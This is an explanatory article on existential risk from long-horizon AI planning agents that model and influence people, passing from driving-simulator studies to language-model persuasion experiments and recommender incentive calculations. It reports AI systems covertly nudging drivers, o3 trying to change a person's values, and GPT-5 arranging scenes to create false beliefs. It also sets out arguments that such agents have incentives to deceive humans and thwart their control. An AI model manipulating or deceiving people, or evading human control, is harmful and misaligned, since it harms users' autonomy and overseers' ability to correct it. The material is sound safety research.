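# Existential risk from long-horizon planning agents that model human responses

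## What is a planning agent that models people?

A planning agent is a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes those that best serve its goal. Some planning agents also predict what people will believe, want or do in response to each possible action. Roboticists build such agents so that machines can share roads and rooms with people. Several AI researchers think that far more capable versions that plan much further ahead could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They worry that influencing people, or removing their ability to intervene, can become a useful step in a plan whose goal has nothing to do with people.

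*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) described a self-driving car that predicted how a human driver would react to its manoeuvres and used the prediction to make the driver slow down, change lanes or go first at an intersection. The car existed only in a driving simulator and nobody considers it a threat, but it had most of the parts of a planning agent that models people.

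### Agents, rewards and models

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University policy research centre, offers no single definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. Systems become more agentic as their goals and environments grow more complex and as they plan, adapt and act more on their own. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also does not seek a canonical definition. As a workable minimum, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue some goal.

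Engineers often express an agent's goal as a reward, a number that goes up when things go well. The car's reward was a formula that favoured high speed and penalised collisions. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without a good strategy. It acts and receives reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described reward as a running report of how good the world is right now, which the agent uses to work out what to pursue.

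A trained agent's aim may differ from what its developers intended. The car is less prone to this because it computes its plans directly from the formula, but the formula can still misstate what the engineers want. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) reports that in follow-up experiments, a reward balancing safety against progress sometimes led the car to drive dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collide with it.

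To plan, an agent also needs a world model, a way to predict what its actions will lead to. The part that predicts people is the human model. In the car, both are written explicitly in the code, as equations for how vehicles move and a formula for how drivers respond. In a large neural network, a world model may exist only implicitly, spread over millions of numerical weights, and it can be hard to tell whether one is there.

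### How the car plans around a driver

Sadigh's team built the human model from recordings of a person driving in the simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, and then assumed that any driver the car met would act to maximise that reward.

A full treatment of two drivers on a road would be a game in which each reasons about the other's reasoning. Solving that game takes too long for a moving car, so Sadigh simplified it. The driver, in her version, takes the car's plan as settled and makes the best reply to it. Write c for the car's planned movements over a short window, h for the driver's movements, D(c, h) for the driver's reward and R(c, h) for the car's. The driver's reply to a plan c is then

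h(c) = the h that makes D(c, h) largest,

and the car searches for the plan c that makes R(c, h(c)) largest. It does so by small adjustments, which means that it must compute how its reward changes as the plan changes:

dR/dc = ∂R/∂c + (∂R/∂h) × (dh/dc)

The term ∂R/∂c is the direct effect, such as arriving sooner by driving faster. The product after it is the effect through the driver, which is how much the driver's reply shifts when the plan shifts, times what the car gains from that shift. At the driver's best reply, no small change in h improves D, so the slope of D in that direction is zero. Differentiating that condition gives a formula for dh/dc. Without the product, the car would treat the driver as a moving obstacle whose path it can forecast but cannot alter. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the driver did, and plans again.

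Ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience tried the system, using a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the car's reward covered speed and collisions. In the experimental runs, Sadigh added a term for an effect on the human, such as a penalty on the square of the driver's speed, and the car planned how to achieve it. It merged in front of drivers, who braked, and occupied two lanes, so that they moved into the third. At the intersection, it backed up slightly and they crossed first. Each difference from the control runs was statistically significant, although real drivers behaved as intended less exactly than a simulated driver who matched the human model perfectly.

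Sadigh wrote the effect on people into the reward, so the study shows that such a car can steer people when its designers ask for it. Her team also ran simulations in which the car had only to reach its destination as fast as possible, and it learned to cut in front of the other driver to get there sooner. Though cutting in is only a little rude, this result matters more to the larger debate because nobody had asked the car to affect anyone.

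Roboticists saw this as progress, and they had decent reasons. A car that only stays out of everyone's way drives defensively and is hard for others to read. Human drivers influence one another constantly. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car that edges into the next lane so that the traffic there makes room, and presents such influence as a route to safer outcomes. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that the car was more efficient when its planning accounted for how people would react to it than when it only planned to avoid people. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) added courtesy towards the other driver to the car's planning.

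The human model was crude. It treated all drivers alike and assumed they could foresee the car's next moves, and Sadigh wrote that it would certainly not work well in adversarial situations. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) later compared a driver model of the same general type, replicated from an existing controller, with natural driving. The model predicted the correct tactical behaviour only 40% of the time. Yet Sadigh's car shifted the behaviour of its ten drivers in the intended directions. At least in a simple setting, influencing people seems to require a less accurate model than predicting them does.

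### How far ahead an agent looks

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers consequences when choosing an action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a dog, which comes running when called because a treat may follow, but presumably does nothing for the sake of a treat next spring. People will work now for a holiday next year. An agent that gives no weight to anything beyond a short, fixed period is called myopic. Sadigh's car is myopic even though it re-plans constantly, because re-planning moves its window forward without lengthening it.

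Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon less abruptly, through a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than 0.01%. With a factor of 0.99, those figures are about 90% and 37%. The horizon in real time also depends on the length of a step. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value. Those 300 steps take half a minute for an agent that acts ten times a second and about ten months for one that acts once a day.

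A short horizon limits which effects influence an agent's choices, but not the ones it can predict. Cohen has proposed a design in which an agent works inside a sealed room and receives reward only for what happens there before the door opens. He told the Center for AI Policy that an intelligent enough agent would still understand how its actions affected the whole universe, but that those effects would have no bearing on its choices.

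Engineers have reasons to want longer planning horizons. Sadigh listed a longer horizon among the things her car would need before it could go on a road. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) presented one way to provide it. The team solved a coarser, longer game between car and driver and used its value to guide the short-range planner. The resulting plans accounted for how each party could influence the other, and the team judged the driving safer and more effective than that of existing methods.

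The planning horizon is easy to confuse with the task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a task time horizon of a day can do jobs that take a skilled person a day. It might do them through several hundred short steps, each chosen because it fixes the current error or because people in the training data tended to do that next. It doesn't need to consider what will happen to the finished work, or to the people who use it, in six months. Even an agent that plans the whole job may not plan beyond it. The textbook describes a planner that looks ahead as far as its destination and no further. Conversely, a toy program with a discount factor of 0.999 gives weight to rewards a thousand steps away but may be useless at any work a person would pay for.

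A system's behavior does not always show whether it is planning. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long games. But Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, regards it as an open question how far AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its actions and uses them to decide what to do.

### Two definitions of the dangerous kind

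The debate centers on two attempts to define which agents deserve concern. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a peer-reviewed article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell (2024), defines a long-term planning agent (LTPA) as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen calls long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example in current research.

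This definition excludes myopic agents and, in Cohen's view, systems that purely imitate humans, however well, because their output advances a goal about as competently as the person they copy would have. The definition sets no threshold for "long", requires no level of ability, and does not mention people. It also depends on what an algorithm is designed to do, so it does not clearly cover a system that picks up long-range planning as a by-product of training for something else. Cohen grants that harm does not follow from the definition alone, so the ban he and his co-authors propose covers only sufficiently capable LTPAs. He says some LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", but no one has a solid understanding of how to make those.

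In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines a dangerous system as one that combines advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. MuZero does this when it learns a model of a board game or video game and plans within it. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a program that writes an excellent business plan on request but doesn't use the plan to pursue anything. A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans. Such a system could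 predict, roughly as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

Carlsmith says he does not assume long-term objectives, whereas an LTPA is defined by its long horizon. Cohen and colleagues, in turn, leave capability out of their definition but include it in their proposed rule. Neither definition explicitly requires the agent to model humans. Strategic awareness is hard to imagine without such a model, though, because an agent cannot work out the consequences of resisting shutdown unless it can predict what the people able to shut it down would do.

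Sadigh's car meets neither definition. It plans over too short a window to be a long-term planning agent (LTPA), and Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars have strategic awareness, though he says he has not looked into the matter closely. The car does combine a working model of humans with a planner. This combination can evidently exist without endangering humanity, so the case for alarm has to rest on what a longer horizon, greater capability and a broader view of the world would add.

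### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Writers use "persuasion", "manipulation" and "deception" differently, so the terms need defining. Persuasion in the broad sense is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that serves the influencer's end and works covertly or by bypassing the person's reasoning. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief to bring about some end. A financial adviser who shows a client a fund's record is persuading. If she mentions the fees only once the client is too tired to ask about them, she is manipulating, and if she makes up the record, she is deceiving.

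In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) drew on other fields' accounts of manipulation and found that the possible notions depend on four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise its reward. A recommender system, for example, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Carroll and colleagues define intent by function rather than by mental state. A system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these criteria to European law, values the intent criterion because it separates a systematic pattern of influence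 from an accident. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of what the system is doing to them, and harm is whether they end up worse off.

Whether manipulation must be covert is contested. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as the covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. A test for covertness could miss, for instance, an app whose users know it was designed to keep them scrolling and scroll on anyway. Manipulation is also hard to identify in practice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tracks it through shifts in users' beliefs, but a shift on its own is only evidence of persuasion in the broad sense. Whether it was manipulation depends on how the system produced the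 shift.

The car is a mixed case by these criteria. It has an incentive, because a slower driver means a higher reward, and it has intent in the functional sense, because the product in its equation calculates how its behaviour affects its objective through the person. But it acts in plain view and delays the driver by a few seconds, and a driver who brakes is right that there is a car ahead. One follow-up comes closer to meeting the criteria. Sadigh had the car nudge into a driver's lane to find out whether the driver was paying attention, and the nudging car judged this better than a car that only watched. The driver would probably take the move for an attempt to merge and would not know that it was a test.

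Carroll and colleagues observe that long horizons give a system more opportunities for manipulation. An agent that plans for the next decade might gain a great deal by changing what a person will believe next year, whereas one that considers only the next few seconds would gain nothing. Cohen and colleagues go much further, arguing that reinforcement learning agents that plan over a long horizon far more effectively than humans present particular risks. In their view, giving an advanced system the objective of maximising its reward, and then at some point withholding reward, creates a strong incentive for it "to take humans out of the loop" whenever it can. They hold that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart human control, and that testing a sufficiently capable one is unlikely to reveal the danger.

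## Do today's systems plan ahead and predict how people respond?

Engineers wrote both a planner and a human model into the code of Sadigh's car. They build most of today's capable agents around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, without writing either part by hand. If such an agent can plan or predict how people will react, it learned to do so in training, and researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it has these abilities. Their tests suggest that current agents have a good part of each, but there is much less evidence that they combine the two over long horizons.

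### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a model of its environment. Anyone who can observe how the agent acts when given different goals can compute an approximate version of that model from its choices alone. The result means that such an agent can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model and that an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

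The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof assumes that these probabilities never change, and a world model is an estimate of all of them. A goal is a series of sub-goals to be reached in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. The agent may be imperfect. Its failure rate is δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

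The estimate P̂ that an observer can extract then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a transition's probability is estimated from an agent's behavior. If the transition happens half the time and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.25 for goals of depth 10, 0.075 for depth 100 and 0.024 for depth 1,000. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.07 if the agent handles goals of depth 1,000.

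The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: over a long run of pulls, the door opens on at most 30% of them, or it opens on more than 30%. The agent's first move must show which outcome it is aiming for, and a competent agent aims for the more likely one. She repeats this with other cut-offs until she finds the one where the agent's choice changes, which is close to the true frequency. The agent needs to be competent only at a small set of such goals.

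Richens and colleagues also proved that a myopic agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach on the very next step, even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. Only goals with several steps require a world model, so the longer the goals an agent can achieve, the more it must have learned about how its environment works. The error bound still allows an agent to know little about rare events, because a small absolute error can be a large relative error when an event's probability is tiny.

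The team tried the method on a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The team still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains information about its environment but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent uses this information to plan. Nor does it show that a capable agent must model people. People could count as part of the environment, but their beliefs and desires are hidden, and they learn, so the same words can work once and fail later. Both facts violate the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments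 and to agents that act with some randomness, although the model that can be extracted from a randomised agent is worse. In theory, this removes the first obstacle. An agent whose goals never depend on anyone's reaction would still have no need to learn about people.

### Long tasks and long plans

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the task time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 214 minutes at a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates are rough, as METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A long task time horizon also does not necessarily mean a long planning horizon.

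In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on families of progressively longer tasks. They measured length by the fewest actions needed to complete a task (buying headphones for under $200 online takes eight), and lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The study covered more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As tasks got longer, success rates at first held steady or fell gradually, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately on websites and later on databases and operating systems.

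To find out why, the team had a language model read the failed runs and label the causes. Planning errors and forgetting stood out. In a typical planning error, an agent migrating a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. In a typical case of forgetting, an agent told to buy only new goods put a refurbished item in the basket after a long detour, although the instruction was still in its context (the text the model can draw on). The labels deserve moderate trust. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with one human expert's (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

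A sharp drop can occur even when an agent plans well. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 dependent steps only about 36% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors compound this way and conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their data cannot settle that, since the only models they ran in all four settings were GPT-5-mini, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 4. METR's figures suggest that newer models complete much longer tasks, whatever the reason.

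Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that the step-by-step reasoning of language models is not planning. They model a reasoning agent as one that scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose action A scores slightly better than action B, but A leads to a dead end and B leads, one step later, to a reward of M. The agent takes A and gets nothing, and because M can be any size, the loss has no upper limit. Beam search, which keeps several promising paths open at once, can fail too, because enough attractive dead ends will crowd out the right path. Looking one step ahead before choosing is enough to avoid some traps that catch every agent that scores actions only by how good they look now.

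Their experiments are consistent with this. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer questions by following links through a network of facts. When it chose links one at a time, it often started with a wrong one that looked promising, and it rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, the different methods did equally well, and when they forced a wrong one, all of them failed. They then added a planner that simulates several possible futures, uses the results to choose one action, takes it and plans again, much as Sadigh's car did. With the planner, the small model often beat the much larger GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step.

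How much this tells us about current agents depends on whether they reason through a series of short-sighted choices, as Wang and colleagues assume. The proofs cover scores that leave out the future. If the scores a model gives its possible next steps already reflected long-term results, picking the highest one would be excellent planning, much as a strong chess player makes farsighted moves on instinct. Wang and colleagues grant that reinforcement learning can build long-range considerations into a model's parameters in advance, and object only that such a model cannot revise its early commitments as it goes. The study therefore shows that step-by-step reasoning does not guarantee foresight, and that one small model lacked it. It also shows that a developer can add an external long-term planner with little effort, so short-sightedness in a language model is not much of a safeguard.

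### Predicting people

Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires "theory of mind". The classic test is a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is out. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look for it in the basket. Language models can pass written versions of this test, but several researchers found that small changes to the story made them much less accurate.

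Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur (2025), further on the choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than existing models from cognitive science did. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore, Cooper and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour doesn't require understanding how beliefs cause actions. For example, one can predict where someone will look for an object with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. An agent trying to change what that person does also needs to know which of their beliefs to change and how. Moore, Cooper and colleagues call this ability planning theory of mind, and it corresponds closely to combining a planner with a model of how people respond.

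Developers can train language models to do something like planning around people's responses. CollabLLM (2025) scores each of a model's replies by its effect on later turns of the conversation. During training, a simulated user responds to the reply, the conversation continues, and the algorithm rewards the reply according to how things turn out. A clarifying question may therefore score higher than a quick answer, even though the question has no immediate use. The score depends on a prediction of how a person will respond, but that prediction happens during training, so the finished model need not simulate anyone. Nothing beyond the conversation counts towards the score.

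### Persuading a target whose mind is hidden

Large trials have found that language models can change people's minds, but a model might do this by reciting good arguments without modeling the listener. Moore's team designed a game, MindGames, to rule that out. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises or lowers three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them, and the target likes some of these and dislikes others. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

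The target was a bot that chose rationally, answered questions honestly and never volunteered information. The persuader could not lie to it. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target leans towards C. The target values both faster development and safety, so it switches to A if the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals the merits of B, the target chooses B. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing exactly two facts but loses by revealing everything, so winning requires steering the target away from what it would choose with full information.

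The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition. People won 29% of the hidden games, while o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning" model that writes out long working before it answers, won 18%. The model's result was not reliably above 10%, which the researchers set as a generous level for chance. In the revealed games, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The 124 human participants were not strong players, and many never won.

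The model lost the hidden games mainly because it revealed facts too early. Its first message gave away 2.3 facts on average, against 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions about what the target knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that o1-preview has no causal model of other minds, but their follow-up tests suggest that it could do the planning once it had the information, and that it lacked the habit of seeking that information. Its success rose from about 20% to 60% when the prompt included an example of a won game, and to 80% when the game offered an explicit choice between asking and revealing. These two variants covered only 20 games each, and a plain hint that the model might ask about the target's preferences did not help.

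### Persuading people

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the bot with human beings. The first experiment kept the bot and compared o3 with the human results from the year before. In the second, human targets played a role with assigned likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by that standard. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The persuaders won the following shares of their games:

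| Target | Target's mind | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot with a hidden mind, o3 did no better than someone revealing facts at random. Chance is low in this game because two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil everything and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts picked at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

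(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed factor is the chance of hitting both useful ones given that the harmful ones are avoided. The product peaks at about 7.5% when n is 6.

o3 had a higher success rate than people in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only where the persuader could see the target's mind. For the games where the target's mind was hidden, we can safely conclude only that o3 clearly beat chance and did no worse than people. It asked few questions in these hidden games. In the second experiment, it averaged 0.4 questions and 4.4 revealed facts per hidden game, while human persuaders averaged 1.6 questions and 1.9 revealed facts.

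The method that failed against the bot worked on people for two reasons. People volunteer what they care about, so a persuader needn't ask. And when two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck to its first choice, whereas a person might switch to the one the persuader wanted. Even so, in the second experiment the human targets almost never made a choice that was worse for them than the bot's would have been given the same messages, and in 19% of games they made a better one.

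Helpfulness cannot be the full explanation, though. Moore and colleagues calculated how often the same messages would have persuaded the bot. In the second experiment's hidden games, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time, but they persuaded people 51% of the time. In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what a target valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an attempt to change how much weight the person gave to safety.

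The experiments with people were small. The researchers discarded 229 of 413 games in the second experiment and 276 of 422 in the third, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values the target was supposed to have. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games. Moore's team also notes that o3 may have failed against the bot for other reasons, including limited working memory and the bot's unnatural way of talking. A model trained on cooperative human conversation may handle an uncooperative partner badly.

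These results count against the idea that o3 steers people by modelling their minds and planning with that model, since it failed the one task that required this. But they also show that a system can influence people without that ability, which is consistent with Sadigh's car influencing drivers despite its crude model of them. The revealed condition may be less artificial than it seems, because an assistant with months of someone's messages on file already has a good deal of information about what that person believes and wants.

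### Changing beliefs without talking

o3 dates from April 2025, and Moore's team did not test anything newer. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested later models, including GPT-5, on a different task in which the agent changes beliefs by acting. It receives a list of things that certain characters should believe, and it can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers and change their settings. Suppose Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room while it is really at reception. The agent takes Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks something false, or several such conditions at once.

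Of the 600 tasks, 440 required creating at least one false belief, and GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of those. Human participants succeeded on about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 on about 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 34%. Two older Claude models solved almost none. All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider that encouraging, although the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. GPT-5's performance also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, so it may rely on verbal associations rather than one general skill.

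The human baseline is modest. It comes from 40 online participants who had passed two easy practice tasks. Each tried 15 of the problems once, using a drag-and-drop display, whereas the models worked in text. People with more practice or more at stake might do better.

GPT-5's results do not show that it has acquired the ability o3 lacked, because its task never required it to discover what anyone thinks. Slater's characters go where they are told, notice everything that happens in the room and draw no conclusions of their own, and the agent knows these rules from the start. That makes the task closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, at which o1-preview and o3 were already better than people. The new finding is that a language model can carry out a short sequence of actions, each chosen for what somebody will see and therefore believe. Success fell as the number of goals grew.

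Slater's team set every goal, as Moore's did, and gave the models no reason to want it. The experiments therefore measure whether a model can change beliefs when told to. They provide no evidence about when a model would try to create a false belief to achieve some other goal.

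## Why would such an agent have a reason to change people?

An agent has a reason to influence people whenever its reward depends on what they do and its actions can change what they do. The reward need not refer to anyone's beliefs or desires. Sadigh's simulated car, for example, cut in front of other drivers because that got it to its destination sooner, although nobody had told it to cut in.

The usual example is a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts a social media user sees next. Its designers might reward it for clicks, since clicks are easy to count and people tend to click on things that interest them. The system can get clicks by learning what a user likes and showing it to them, or by turning the user into someone who clicks more or whose clicks are easier to predict. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) quotes a talk in which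 Stuart Russell described how this could happen. He said that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get more reward, and here the state of the world is your brain, so "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

### A test for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this worry into a test that designers can apply to a causal influence diagram of a system before training it. Each variable in the diagram is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Square nodes are decisions, diamonds are utilities (what the agent maximises, such as its reward), and round nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it decides. The theory covers a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy, which is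 a rule for what to do in every situation.

In the recommender's diagram, the user's original opinions inform a model of those opinions, which the system uses to decide what to post. The posts affect the user's later opinions. The posts and later opinions together determine the clicks, which are the system's utility.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means by which it can obtain more utility. To define this exactly, Everitt's team imagines an agent that already behaves optimally and then changes one thing. X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent really made. Write U for the agent's utility and U(X_d) for its utility in this hypothetical case. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

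E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some d, where E is the expected value given what the agent knows. For the recommender, the hypothetical case is a user who has seen one set of posts but holds the opinions that a different set would have produced. If the mismatch changes the expected number of clicks, then the system's effect on opinions is part of how it earns clicks.

The graphical test is much simpler. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, at least some numbers would produce the incentive. The recommender's diagram contains the path

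posts → later opinions → clicks

so it may have a reason to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it might stir up strong emotions because it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

The user's original opinions fail the test. The recommender might do better if they had been different, but it has no control over them. Carey's team added this restriction because an earlier definition counted things an agent could never bring about. Under that definition, a chess program would always have had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once.

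Side effects also fail this test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proved that the same path condition applies to their definition of intention. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. A recommender that shows infuriating posts because angry people click more intends the anger in this sense, but the anger is a side effect if it shows the posts only because they are topical.

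The product in Sadigh's equation measures such a path, from the car's plan through the driver to the car's reward. *Agent Incentives* models a single round of posts and clicks, but *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) finds the same incentive in a recommender that pursues engagement over the long term. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that long-horizon training gives such systems a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

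### When influence pays

A diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. For that we need numbers, and the ones below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5. A provocative post gets a click with probability only 0.3, but it shifts the user, who from then on clicks on whatever appears with probability 0.8. The recommender shows one post per step, and its discount factor is γ. If it stays neutral forever, its expected discounted clicks are

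0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

If it provokes the user once, they are

0.3 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² + … = 0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that provocation pays when

0.3(1 − γ) + 0.8γ > 0.5, which simplifies to γ > 0.4.

A myopic agent, with γ = 0, compares 0.5 with 0.3 and stays neutral. But the threshold of γ = 0.4 is low, since an agent just above it gives almost no weight to anything more than five steps away.

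Now suppose that it takes k provocative posts in a row to shift the user. The condition becomes

0.3(1 − γᵏ) + 0.8γᵏ > 0.5, which simplifies to γᵏ > 0.4.

If five posts are needed, γ must exceed 0.4^(1/5), or about 0.83. The threshold rises to about 0.98 for fifty posts and about 0.9975 for a year of daily posts. Slow influence is therefore worthwhile only for agents with long horizons, though even a rather short-sighted agent can gain from quick influence.

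Each provocative post loses the agent 0.2 expected clicks, and the shifted user later yields an extra 0.3 per step, so the threshold discount factor is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. This fraction is below 1 whenever the shift brings any later benefit. If a change in someone is permanent, an agent that discounts the future little enough will therefore accept almost any temporary loss to bring it about. If the shift instead took five posts to produce and wore off after one step, it would not be worthwhile at any discount factor.

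Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They consider a person who can shift once, irreversibly, from one set of preferences to another, in a world without chance events. If the agent can get more reward per step in the long run after the shift than it ever could without the shift, every optimal plan causes the shift once the horizon is long enough.

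Agents with short horizons can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. Suppose a neutral post always gets a click with probability 0.5, while a clickbait post gets one with probability 0.7 but leaves a disillusioned user who clicks with probability 0.3 from then on. An agent with discount factor γ prefers clickbait only when 0.7(1 − γ) + 0.3γ > 0.5, which means γ < 0.5, so a more far-sighted agent avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon discourages influence that eventually lowers the agent's reward, but it encourages influence that eventually raises it, whether or not the person is better off.

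### Scoring with a fixed model of the user

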